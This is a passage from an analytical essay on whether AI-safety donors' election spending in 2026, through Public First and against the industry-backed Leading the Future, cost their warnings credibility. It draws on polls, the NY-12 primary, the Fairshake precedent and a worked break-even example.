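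| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman | 4–9 February | 9 | 8 | 23 | 33 |
| Public Policy Polling | 26–27 February | 20 | 19 | 18 | 30 |
| GQR | 25 February – 2 March | 11 | 11 | 25 | 33 |
| Hart Research | 9–13 March | 19 | 14 | 22 | 31 |
| Hart Research | 6–9 May | 21 | 20 | 17 | 28 |
| GQR | 12–14 May | 26 | 23 | 14 | Not given |
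| Emerson College | 16–17 May | 20 | 22 | 11 | 32 |
| Primary result | 23 June | 35 | 39 | 11 | – |

Bores and Lasher both started low and rose, though Leading the Future was attacking Bores but not Lasher. Between GQR's two polls, Bores gained 15 points and Lasher 12, and some of both gains may have come from how the firm treated undecided voters. A simpler explanation than a backlash is that voters who had first named Schlossberg, or nobody, learned who the two assemblymen were. The polls are also noisy. Two firms that interviewed voters in the same week of February put Bores at 20 percent and 11 percent.

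These polls all predate most of the safety-aligned spending, so they can't show whether Public First's ads helped Bores or whether Lasher's June attacks on Bores's donors hurt him. Either is possible, since about a third of Emerson's respondents were still undecided in mid-May.

Lasher had several other advantages. Hochul endorsed him, as did Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from the seat. Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, spent $10 million to help him. He was strong on the Upper West Side, which he represents in the Assembly, and did better than expected in Bores's own part of the district. Jewish Insider describes a race that focused heavily on Israel, in the country's most heavily Jewish district. Bloomberg's spending weakens the case that voters were punishing Bores for his rich backers, since the winner had a billionaire's support. Perhaps voters minded AI and crypto money more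 than other money, or perhaps few of them voted based on the donors.

The voters did not reject AI regulation either. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause on building data centres. When a reporter asked, Bores couldn't name a policy difference between himself and Lasher.

### The candidate and the cause

The attacks made Bores better known, and his name became tied to one issue. Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* described him as the candidate focused on reining in AI companies. That doesn't seem to have been his plan, since he said in his concession speech that he hadn't entered the race "to make a point about AI".

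Bores could tell voters that AI investors feared him, but Lasher could answer that another AI company and a crypto billionaire were backing Bores. If Bores's allies had spent nothing, Lasher couldn't have said this, but Bores would have had only his own campaign's money to answer $8 million in attack ads. The polls in the table didn't measure whether voters thought Bores was honest or independent, so it isn't clear whose account they believed.

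The public standing of the cause is even harder to measure. No published poll seems to have asked voters in the district about AI catastrophe before and after the campaign, or whether learning about Bores's donors changed their minds about it. Nobody appears to have counted how often news reports discussed the donors and how often they discussed the danger from AI.

There is some anecdotal evidence of harm. In *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard*, published in the left-wing economics magazine Dollars & Sense, a resident of the district wrote that the RAISE Act was essentially a version of Anthropic's own safety proposals. A reader who accepted that might well see the law as one company's product, even though the race's winner had sponsored it. The magazine's readers, however, probably distrusted large companies already.

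Headlines about a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI could do similar harm. They present a dispute over whether AI is dangerous as a fight between two businesses, which gives voters little reason to look into the merits. OPB's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) likewise treated the race as an example of tech money making elections expensive.

Lasher encouraged this view in his victory speech, when he told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." This is probably the best evidence that the spending reduced Anthropic's influence somewhat, because a future member of Congress publicly promised not to follow its advice. He also treated Anthropic the same as OpenAI, whose president had helped pay for the attacks on Bores. But according to Rogelberg, Lasher then pledged to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. He had reason to believe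 in those rules before any super PAC took an interest in the race, so the speech can't show whether a politician who still needed convincing would have stopped listening.

Leicht thinks the fight damaged the reputation of AI policy spending and is scaring politicians away from the subject. He reports that many early donors were unhappy with the result, but gives no figures. He also wants future donors to spread their money among more groups, so the failure of a concentrated effort suits his argument. His complaint is about the reputation of the spending, and politicians could decide that AI money is more trouble than it's worth while still believing the 2023 statement on extinction.

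The race also hurt the attackers. OpenAI's employees objected to Brockman's donations afterward, and in October Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give to it again. Calvin pointed out to Axios that the network hadn't celebrated Bores's defeat. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework.

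By November, at least one prominent Democrat was using the warnings against the people who make them. After winning re-election in Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff said that tech titans were building bunkers while warning that their own AI could cause human extinction. He suggested, without denying the danger, that people who believed in it and kept building AI were hypocrites. They would face that accusation even if they had never given to a campaign.

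### What two lost primaries can't show

People remember these races partly because such heavy spending failed so publicly. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed in 2026 won, and several of Bankman-Fried's other candidates had won or were well ahead when Flynn lost. Donors also tend to spend most where they expect a hard fight, so their most expensive races will include many losses even if the spending helps.

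Both races were Democratic primaries, so they can't show whether safety-aligned money makes Republicans hear a warning as a Democratic one. They also tested voters' trust in politicians rather than in scientists who warn about AI. A Manhattan voter who decided that Bores was beholden to Anthropic might never have heard of Hinton, in which case the race could not have reduced her trust in him.

A survey could still ask voters in the 12th district what they remember about the donors and how worried they are about AI. But people who can name a super PAC's funders follow politics more closely than others, and may already have held different views about AI. Comparing the district with its neighbours would be of limited use, because New York's television stations broadcast the same ads across the whole city. Only the mailers, text messages and other targeted advertising would differ.

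## What is lost by staying out of elections

A warning about AI catastrophe can reduce the danger only if someone with power acts on it. Opponents of election spending by AI safety groups worry that it will damage the groups' credibility, while supporters reply that elections help decide which officials hear the warnings. If the only donors who care about AI are investors who want light rules, members of Congress may think it too risky to act on Geoffrey Hinton's advice, even if his reputation is intact.

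### How a single-issue super PAC makes a threat

Most industry groups spend cautiously. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, a blog post that draws on conversations with political consultants, says they usually give to incumbents who are sure to win and to both sides in close races, hoping the winner will take their calls first. AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobbying group, also spends heavily to defeat members of Congress who oppose its cause. Politicians know this, so the threat alone often deters opposition.

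A single-issue super PAC with enough money can copy AIPAC's method. It picks an opponent and runs ads about whatever voters in her district already dislike about her. The ads rarely mention the donors' issue, because few voters would change their vote over it. Only other politicians need to know why the group is attacking her, and they find out from the news coverage when she loses.

In a hypothetical example, a member of Congress is considering sponsoring a strict AI bill. She thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a super PAC will respond by spending $10 million against her, which would cut her chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. On average, the threat lowers her chance of re-election by 1 point (0.05 × 20). If support from voters who care about AI would raise it by only half a point, a member who puts re-election first will drop the bill, even though the super PAC has spent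 nothing in her district.

### Fairshake's record

Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, used this method in 2024. According to Astral Codex Ten, Fairshake raised $260 million, compared with $87 million for AIPAC and $20 million for a property-industry group that is usually the next largest.

Fairshake's best-known target was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman and critic of crypto who was running for the Senate in California. Three weeks before the primary, she learned that Fairshake was about to spend roughly $10 million against her. She had never heard of the group, and it had taken her years to raise $30 million for her whole campaign, according to The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Influence Game* (2024). The ads attacked her over her treatment of her staff, and she came third. An unnamed political operative summed up the message to other politicians as "we'll end your career".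 That autumn, Fairshake and an affiliate spent $40 million to help Bernie Moreno defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who had also criticised crypto, according to Bankless, a crypto news outlet.

The industry soon got much of what it wanted. Two months after Porter's defeat, the House passed a pro-crypto bill with votes from both parties. Donald Trump spoke at a crypto conference, and Kamala Harris signalled her support. After the election, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value. Axios' *Leading crypto PAC has already raised $193M for 2026* (2026) reported that Fairshake entered the midterm year with nearly $60 million more than it had spent in 2024.

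It's hard to know how much of this Fairshake caused. The candidates it supported won 85 percent of their primaries, but they often had other help. According to Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, AIPAC and its employees also spent in all 29 races that Fairshake's main committee targeted, about $32 million to Fairshake's $41 million. Some people in the crypto industry privately wondered whether Fairshake had chosen its races to share in AIPAC's victories. Porter might have lost anyway, and Trump's win would probably have made federal policy friendlier to crypto even without a super PAC.

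The threat of election spending also had limits. In December 2025, Mueller expected crypto super PACs to start spending against senators who stood in the way of a major crypto bill (*Democrats in crypto talks are working against the campaign-season clock*, 2025). In May 2026, Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee voted 9–2 against such a bill, although Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, had about $165 million and had yet to name its targets, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026). Semafor's *Crypto, and its cash, gets snarled in the Senate* reported that senators in both parties had reservations about the legislation.

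A threat can fail even when a politician takes it seriously, because it gives her a reason to change position only if changing keeps her safe. Brown softened his tone on crypto when he ran for the Senate again in 2026. A pro-crypto super PAC and its sister group still spent $8 million opposing him, according to the Washington Examiner's *Crypto PACs still targeting Sherrod Brown even after he softened criticism*, and he won.

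### The case for matching the money

Leading the Future copied Fairshake's method as well as its structure. Its Republican arm spent about $372,000 broadcasting an ad that promoted Chris Gober in his Texas primary without explicitly mentioning AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Leading the Future also announced early on that it would try to defeat Alex Bores. Sacha Haworth, a critic of the network who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said it wanted to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out" on AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta was also funding super PACs in Texas and California and that Google and Meta were both backing another.

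Daniel Eth, who had studied the crypto campaign, first concluded that the AI industry would achieve similar political dominance "unless something changes". A week after news of the safety-aligned network broke, he argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the network had changed the outlook. A candidate faces a difficult choice when all the rich donors oppose what voters want, but she can safely side with voters if there are donors on both sides. Polls showed that voters wanted AI regulated.

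In the invented example, suppose the member of Congress expects an allied super PAC to defend her, so that an attack would cut her chance of re-election by 8 points instead of 20. The threat now lowers her chance by 0.4 points on average, less than the half-point she gains from voters, so she sponsors the bill. The ally may never have to spend anything in her district either.

Eth also expected each safety-aligned dollar to have more effect than an opposing one. The first ads in a primary tell voters who a candidate is and later ones repeat it, so a smaller budget can achieve most of what a larger one does. He thought a fight between two big super PACs would make AI a more prominent issue, which would help the side voters agreed with. He also argued that a well-funded opponent of the AI companies would surprise politicians, who had always known that the companies themselves could spend a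 lot on elections. He still suggested that Public First match its rival dollar for dollar.

The donors and organisers made the simpler case that they were countering the industry's money. Brad Carson and Chris Stewart said at the launch that they would support candidates who defended the public against people trying to "buy their way out of sensible AI regulation", according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000, told Transformer that the industry's political spending worried him and that "I want to counteract as much of that as I can". He named the OpenAI and a16z super PAC as his particular motive. A suspicious listener may find it easier to accept a gift made partly to offset the other side's money than one made to shape the rules.

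After Flynn lost in Oregon, one donor to his campaign decided that a candidate should first have won some local office, and he later gave to Bores partly because Bores had. By June 2026 the donor planned to make campaign donations his main form of giving. He thought his money was unusually useful there because most charitable money can't legally go to candidates, and the limits on direct gifts are the same for a billionaire as for him. This argument supports many people giving modest sums directly to candidates, but it does little to support a $20 million gift from a company.

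### What the money can buy

Whether a threat is believable depends partly on whether ads change votes. Most voters in general elections choose by party. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, including nine of their own, and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on general-election voters' choices. Early contact sometimes changed minds, but the effect faded before the election.

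Television advertising may do somewhat better. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw compared places that saw different amounts of advertising between 2000 and 2018. They found that advertising moved votes, and moved far more of them in races for lower offices than in presidential races. Voters presumably learn something from an ad for an unfamiliar candidate for state treasurer, whereas almost all of them already have a view of the presidential candidates.

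Outside money has its best chance of changing the result in primaries, because all the candidates belong to the same party and many are unknown. A 2017 study by Adam Bonica found that the candidate who raised the most money usually won a contested primary, and that candidates who fell behind in early fundraising were more likely to drop out within 90 days. Early money also attracted support from party professionals. But Bonica warned that donors may simply give to the candidates who are most likely to win.

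On this evidence, money helps most when it arrives early and keeps a serious candidate in the race. Flynn's seven-to-one advantage in outside money wasn't enough to win. In Manhattan, most of the safety-aligned money arrived late, when each additional ad probably had the least effect.

The AI networks concentrated on primaries. Sledge calculated that they spent $50.7 million on them and put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept, which published his analysis, took this as a sign that the industry had noticed how unpopular AI had become. That may be true, but a network that believed the research would also have spent most of its money in primaries, which usually decide who goes to Congress from safe seats.

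### Who won in 2026

Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and 10 of them (59 percent) won. Leading the Future backed 48, and 41 of them (85 percent) won, according to NDTV Profit. Two of Leading the Future's races, including Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith's Senate race in Mississippi, had not been called when those figures were published, so its final total could have been slightly higher.

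The gap is weak evidence of which network spent better. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. If its 48 candidates had begun with an average 85 percent chance of winning, about 41 would have won without its help. Most of its larger bets in competitive races failed. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. It was a very good year for Democrats, so many of those Republicans would probably have lost regardless of who paid for their ads.

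*Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (Moore, 2026) describes AI, crypto and pro-Israel groups with different aims spending to help the same centrists in Democratic primaries. When such a candidate wins, each group can claim the victory.

A win matters to a donor only if the winner acts differently from the person who would otherwise have held the seat. The table lists some of the races where the outcome or the winner's later statements are known. It also draws on UA.News and Miller and colleagues.

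| Candidate | Backer and amount | Result | Position on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | Public First, over $1.6M | Won | Promised to regulate chatbots and require transparency |
| Scott Singer, Republican, Florida | Public First, nearly $0.9M, plus $0.7M against a primary rival | Won primary, lost to Jared Moskowitz | Not given |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida | Leading the Future, $0.3M | Won | Not given |
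| Jimmy Panetta, Democrat, California | Leading the Future, nearly $0.6M | Won | Stressed innovation and competitiveness in federal law |
| Byron Donalds, Republican, Florida governor | Leading the Future, over $2M | Won | Supported state AI rules that its donors oppose |
| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana | Leading the Future, $0.6M | Lost | Not given |
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina senator | Committees tied to Leading the Future, $4.8M | Lost | Not given |

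Foushee's race is perhaps the one that safety-aligned money is most likely to have decided. NDTV Profit says she narrowly won her primary against a progressive challenger, Nida Allam, although Miller and colleagues describe it as an easy win. If the race was close, $1.6 million might have made the difference. Even then, the value of electing her would depend on how Allam would have voted on AI. Lasher and Bores both supported strict rules, so even a Bores victory would have been worth less to Public First than the cost suggested.

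Leading the Future had the same trouble with winning candidates it had backed. Donalds accepted its help and then disagreed with its donors about state laws. Ben McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after winning in Utah. Neither man needs to fear the network yet, because his next election is some way off, and the network might still persuade them in private. Even so, their statements suggest that its money gives it less control over candidates than the Fairshake comparison implied.

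### Did the threats frighten anyone?

Win rates leave out politicians who changed course before anyone attacked them, the group the money was supposed to influence most. Their decisions rarely leave a public record, because a bill that a member was too nervous to introduce looks the same as one she never thought of. No published study seems to have measured whether legislators became less willing to sponsor AI bills after Leading the Future launched.

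Some events are consistent with politicians being afraid. Governor Hochul weakened Bores's AI safety bill four months after the network appeared. But companies had also lobbied against the bill, and she could have had her own objections. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, faced direct pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, though it came from the White House. He attacked AI super PACs and tech billionaires during his campaign for the state Senate and won, according to Axios.

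There is better evidence that the threat weakened during 2026. Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026) reports that Sledge observed general-election candidates presenting themselves as more committed to AI safety and legal limits. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, said after the election that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of being on the wrong side of voters than of pro-AI spending, according to the syndicated story at NDTV Profit. Jacquez favours regulation, so he would also like them to believe this. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

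In his concession speech, Bores said that "AI oligarchs" had tried to make people afraid to stand up to them, but had instead learned how ready people were to push back (WYSU, 2026). Public First's supporters can claim some credit for this if their money kept his race close. Had he been heavily outspent and lost by 20 points, with nobody defending him, other legislators might have drawn a more frightening lesson. They might equally have blamed the loss on Lasher's powerful endorsements. It is unclear which lesson they would have drawn, because nobody knows what would have happened without the $15 million.

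Voters may have become hostile to AI money from either side. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 3,000 likely voters about candidates supported by AI-linked PACs, and about three-quarters said such support would make them less likely to back the candidate. They were also more worried about election spending by AI companies than by crypto companies or AIPAC. People often tell pollsters they would punish a candidate for something they later ignore. But if these voters meant it, a group that copied Leading the Future's method to protect its allies could harm those allies.

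Public First copied much of it. Koltai, who analysed more than 300 online video campaigns, found that its committees also ran ads that seemed friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience. Examples from Texas promoted Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican, and Colin Allred, a Democrat, and neither mentioned AI. Such ads make sense for a group trying to win races, but they give the public less reason to believe that it always says what it thinks about AI.

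### If voters already want safeguards

In a CNBC survey, 52 percent of registered voters said companies should pause developing advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32 percent said development should continue. If most voters already agree with the people warning about AI, it isn't obvious why those people need a super PAC.

Public agreement helped the crypto industry's opponents very little, because hardly anyone chose a candidate based on crypto. Voters protect a legislator when they care enough to reward her. In the invented example, if sponsoring the AI bill gained her 2 points instead of half a point, the 1-point threat would not stop her, even without an ally. Matching the industry's money makes a difference only when voters care a little, but not enough to outweigh the threat on their own.

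When Eth wrote, AI was probably in that middle range. Exit polls suggest that by November 2026 the fight over data centres had moved it towards the top of that range or beyond. A donor who expected this in 2025 would have had less reason to give, but few people expected it.

Public anger also doesn't protect every kind of rule. A senator can satisfy voters by opposing a data centre and then help remove a testing requirement that none of them has heard of. People who worry about catastrophe care a great deal about details such as who tests a model and whether anyone can block it. Donors and lobbyists probably have most influence over these details, which popular support for "safeguards" can't settle.

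Blocking a law in Congress is easier than passing one. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. His side therefore needs only 41 senators to block a strict AI law. Safety advocates also need only 41 to block his donors' main goal, a federal law overriding state ones, and nearly every senator voted against a version of it in July 2025. Staying out of elections would probably hurt safety advocates more if they wanted a new federal regulator than if they mainly wanted to protect existing state laws.

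### A break-even calculation

This example uses invented numbers only to illustrate how much lost credibility the spending could justify. Suppose 40 legislators will listen to a warning about AI catastrophe and may act on it, and election spending would raise that number to 50. Suppose too that the value of the warnings in Congress is the number of these legislators multiplied by how credible each finds the warnings.

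Without spending, the value of 40 friendly legislators is 40 × 1 = 40. With it, the value of 50 is 50 × (1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of credibility lost. The spending increases the value only if the warnings lose less than 20 percent of their credibility with each legislator. If the loss were 30 percent, 50 friendly legislators would be worth only as much as 35 with no loss of credibility.

The answer depends heavily on how many legislators the money adds.

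| Friendly legislators without spending | With spending | Largest loss of credibility worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 42 | 5% |
| 40 | 45 | 11% |
| 40 | 50 | 20% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% |

A defender of spending would object to the first column, because the number of friendly legislators may not stay at 40 if the industry's money goes unanswered. Suppose it would fall to 30 without matching and stay at 40 with it. Matching would then be worth a credibility loss of up to 25 percent, even though it won over no new legislators. This is the best argument for matching, but it holds only if the industry's threat is effective. Evidence from 2024 makes that plausible and evidence from 2026 makes it less so, although Public First's presence may be one reason the threat was weaker in 2026.

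The calculation also assumes that a legislator's usefulness falls in proportion to their doubt about the warnings. But some doubters will still vote for AI safety rules because their voters want them or because they hope for help in the next primary. If half of a friendly legislator's value doesn't depend on the warnings, the acceptable loss in the first example rises from 20 to 40 percent.

Other assumptions lower the acceptable loss of credibility. Voters, foreign governments and AI company staff also hear the warnings, and a campaign donation doesn't make them friendlier. If Congress accounts for half the value of being believed, and everyone else's trust falls by the same percentage as Congress's, the acceptable loss drops from 20 percent to about 11 percent. Damage to reputation may also last longer than a House member's two-year term.

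Nobody has measured *d* for AI donors. In the earlier numerical illustration, a listener who took a donation as a sign of self-interest raised her estimate of the danger by 13 points after the warning, instead of 25. That is a loss of nearly half, far more than 10 new friendly legislators could offset. But if only a third of legislators reacted so strongly and the others ignored the donation, the average loss would be about 16 percent, and the gain from the new legislators would barely outweigh it.

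The number of legislators gained is almost as uncertain. Ten of Public First's candidates won, but many would have won without its money. If three won because of the money and it changed no other legislator's position, the number of friendly legislators would rise from 40 to 43, and a 7 percent loss of credibility would cancel the gain.

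## Whether the form of the spending limits the damage

In the break-even example, donors who win three extra legislators break even if they lose about 7 percent of their credibility. If they lose 16 percent, their 43 friendly legislators are worth only as much as 36 would be with no loss. If a different way of spending cut the loss to 5 percent, the 43 would be worth about 41, slightly more than the 40 the donors started with. People who support AI safety have proposed several other ways of spending, but most address only one or two of the three problems (suspicion of motives, the capture charge and partisan sorting), and some make another of the three worse.

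### Naming the donors

In April 2026, Transformer worked out that at least $5.5 million had reached Public First's super PACs from undisclosed donors. Public First Action had passed that much to the super PACs, and Anthropic had barred its own gift from being used in federal elections, so the money must have come from other donors. The group declined to name them. By the end of September it had passed on more than four times as much, still without naming the donors.

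Transformer found this ironic in a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. It accepted that publishing safety tests and naming donors have different purposes, since the first helps people judge a technology and the second guards against corruption. Michael Cohen, who had given $500,000 under his own name, replied that sending money through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard". Many groups do it, but his reply doesn't help a voter who wants to know whether the people paying for an ad have something to gain. Leading the Future, by contrast, had named the donors behind its election money.

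Disclosure should mainly reduce suspicion of motives. In Abby Wood's experiments, candidates lost support when participants learned that anonymous donors were backing them. Naming Public First's hidden donors would weaken the capture charge if most of them have no stake in AI companies, because it would show that AI companies aren't paying for the group's campaigns. If they hold Anthropic shares, naming them would strengthen the charge, and a suspicious listener may take the group's silence as a sign that they do.

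Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic and Public First Action also kept quiet about this restriction while newspapers wrote that Anthropic was funding the super PACs. Transformer argues that the silence probably helped Public First, because politicians thought it had a rich company behind it. But Anthropic was then blamed for campaigns it had barred its gift from funding. Micah Lasher was still attacking Bores over Anthropic's money in June, two months after the restriction became public.

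A second case is harder to defend. Transformer reported in *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* that Public First Action had given $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latinos. The fund spent $1 million supporting Manny Rutinel in a Colorado House primary and $1 million opposing his rival, Shannon Bird. Neither group announced the donation before the vote, and the fund didn't have to report it until weeks afterwards. The fund's online ads were about immigration, drug prices and voting rights. Public First's spokesman said the fund had decided which ads to run.

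The arrangement was legal, and a Latino group may simply have been better at reaching voters in a district that is 40 percent Latino. But the Democrats' main House super PAC had reportedly discouraged the big AI groups from spending in that race. When donors hide their money because voters would dislike it, they protect the candidate only until a reporter finds out, and the discovery then confirms what critics suspected.

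Naming donors would probably reduce donations, since known donors can face the kind of pressure that OpenAI's employees put on Greg Brockman. Disclosure alone would not satisfy every watchdog. Campaign Legal Center wants stricter disclosure rules, but it also wants to overturn the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend without limit.

### Giving to both parties

Separate Democratic and Republican super PACs are meant to prevent partisan sorting, but they don't address the capture charge, because the same donors fund both. Public First began advertising on the Republican side in February 2026. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), the group promoted Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills on children's online safety and a national AI framework, and Senator Pete Ricketts's efforts to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries. Republican voters could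 support both causes without adopting positions that sounded Democratic.

One reader of Transformer's April article complained that the network was funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against moderate Republicans, and was alienating possible allies on the left by spending in contentious Democratic primaries. The complaint has some force, because a donor who says extinction is at stake and then funds someone indifferent to it looks like an ordinary political operator. But if Public First supported only Republicans with strong records on catastrophic risk, it would have very few to choose from. One of its candidates, Celeste Maloy of Utah, has introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks, according to NDTV Profit.

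The balance between the parties also depends on which group's money people look at. The nonprofit gave $15.4 million to the Democratic arm and $7.9 million to the Republican one, roughly two to one, according to Koltai. The Public First PAC, which collected most of the gifts from named AI company staff, gave $4 million to the Democratic arm and $300,000 to the Republican one, about thirteen to one. Most of that money went out in the months around the Bores race, so the split may be weak evidence of the donors' party loyalties. Even so, a reporter who traces only the researchers' gifts will find money that went almost entirely to Democrats.

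Public First Action also tried to correct the imbalance through persuasion. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* that the group would spend the $15 million on building support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. No published poll seems to show whether the project worked.

Giving to both parties can also anger the one in power. According to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, the White House was displeased that AI donors were funding Leading the Future, which supported Democrats as well as Republicans. A new group loyal to Trump, Innovation Council Action, then announced a $100 million campaign, though almost three months later Transformer could find no record that it had spent anything. The White House might react the same way to AI safety donors who give to both parties.

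### Many donors or one campaign

Anton Leicht expects employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich when their companies go public, and many of them to spend money on AI policy. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that only a few organisations are ready to receive this money. If it all goes through them, opponents will have a single target to attack and raise money against. He also thinks two large networks are bound to end up spending against each other in the same districts, because each treats the other's victories as its own losses.

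He would prefer a range of groups that agree on the need for AI safety but disagree about most other things. A Republican who worries about China could then hear the case from people who share her politics, and a left-wing populist could hear it from a group with no ties to AI companies. If donors told political organisers early what they wanted to fund, new groups could build a reputation before the money arrived.

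This should do most to prevent partisan sorting. It could also reduce suspicion of motives, since groups that argue with each other in public don't look like one coordinated operation. A second warning adds much less if the listener thinks both speakers share a motive, so having more groups helps only if people believe they are independent.

The form of the spending may not limit the damage. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) examined whether Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter who leads the group Humans First, was the conservative face of a movement that effective altruists had started. In Manhattan, the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen ran his own super PAC for Bores, separate from Public First, but reporters added the two groups' spending together.

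The argument for a single campaign, which Leicht describes fairly, is that it would have more political power. Its supporters expect Democrats to lead on regulating technology, and think no Democrat can succeed while opposing labour unions, child-safety groups, the industry and public opinion all at once. They conclude that a serious effort should join that coalition and put all its money behind one strategy. A dozen small groups that disagree with each other can't easily promise to defend a legislator against a $10 million attack.

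Leicht replies that extra money achieves little once politicians have found a way to talk about AI safety that their voters like. He notes that safety advocates used the same argument to predict that Leading the Future would fail. Bores's defeat is consistent with this, though it's only one race. Whether concentrating the money justifies the reputational damage depends on what the money is for. Donors need one large fund that can act quickly to protect an ally under attack, but they probably need messengers with no visible connection to that fund to get a first hearing from politicians who distrust effective altruists.

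Having many groups also has drawbacks, and Leicht accepts most of them. Safety groups would sometimes fight each other in Congress. Experienced political operatives are scarce, and the good ones won't take tactical orders from their funders. Some new groups would exist mainly to take money from naive donors. Nobody has tested whether people find a warning more believable when several unconnected groups pay to spread it.

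### Direct gifts and government careers

Employees of AI companies also give directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic staff by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. The average donor gave over $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. The median gift was $3,500, the legal limit for a single election. Bores received $186,000 and Scott Wiener more than $110,000.

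Brendan Steinhauser, who co-founded the 2024 super PAC Americans for AI Safety and now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that candidates prefer direct contributions because they control how to spend the money. He also thought such contributions might attract less hostility, since an outside group can embarrass a candidate with a bad ad. This is a strategist's opinion, and research on attack ads gives it little support, because groups with small donors did no better than groups with large ones after their donors were disclosed.

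The contribution limit should make it harder to believe that any one donor is buying a politician. It does less to counter the charge of capture, because reporters can still add up donations by employer, as Transformer did for Anthropic. It may also do nothing to prevent partisan sorting, since the two candidates who received the most from Anthropic's employees were both Democrats.

Another drawback of direct gifts is their scale. A reader of the Transformer article pointed out that super PACs had put $25 million into AI-related races, so direct gifts would have to be roughly 20 times as effective per dollar to match them. For the $880,000 in direct gifts, the figure is about 28 times. Some AI safety supporters estimate that a direct gift is more than five times as effective as the same sum spent by an outside group. At five times, the $880,000 would match $4.4 million of outside spending.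 The comparison is slightly unfair to direct gifts, because the $25 million includes both networks' spending and the $880,000 comes from one company's staff.

Direct gifts can also keep the donor out of a government job, because all but the smallest are public and presidential administrations care about loyalty. Officials who choose appointees have to screen many people quickly, so they may reject an AI researcher for donating to a candidate from the other party, even if she gave only because the candidate supported AI safety. One supporter who consulted roughly seven people with policy experience advised most people interested in AI safety to donate anyway, and only those with a realistic chance of a government job to hold back. He knew of no case in which someone's donations had hurt an organisation that didn't work directly with the government, or changed what the public thought of it.

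This advice comes from a handful of people, who disagreed about where to draw the line. The risk still matters for credibility, because a government official may be more persuasive to colleagues than an outside expert. If nearly all the technical people who worry about catastrophe have given to Democrats, a Republican administration will find few it is willing to hire.

Donors could avoid the problem by giving anonymously through a 501(c)(4) group. That protects their careers, but it requires the secrecy that Transformer criticised and, on the estimate above, helps the candidate much less. A researcher who wants to be useful to both parties might do better to leave donating to people who don't want a government job.

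### Separating research from campaigns

Because suspicion of a donor can spread to people who gave nothing, research bodies might protect themselves by sharing no leaders, staff or funders with election groups. Leicht makes this argument about protest groups in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, but it applies equally to super PACs. He cites research on environmental campaigns suggesting that radical activists can help moderates if people see the two as clearly distinct. He doubts this would hold for AI safety, where the same funders often support both. According to Leicht, senior officials in the Trump administration already track AI safety funding and readily dismiss advice they can connect to its major donors.

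In practice the separation is weak. Brad Carson co-founded Public First and is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that advocates AI regulation. Staff of the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, gave directly to Bores and Wiener. So did staff of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. A rule against election work by these organisations wouldn't cover their employees' private gifts. Frank Press's story about the National Academy's missile-defence petition suggests that politicians may judge an institution by its members.

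Under a stricter rule, researchers would not donate at all. They would give up a right that other citizens have, and campaigns would lose some of their most committed donors. A milder version would cover only the people who write reports for governments or run safety tests, whose work depends most on looking neutral. Anthropic can't separate its research from its political spending in this way, because it publishes safety research, sells AI and funds Public First Action.

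Organizations that share a funder don't always take the same position. Transformer, which published the criticism of Public First's secrecy, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Readers who know this should probably trust its criticism more, for the same reason people trusted Wood's mayoral candidate when he said something unexpected.

### Campaigning without election money

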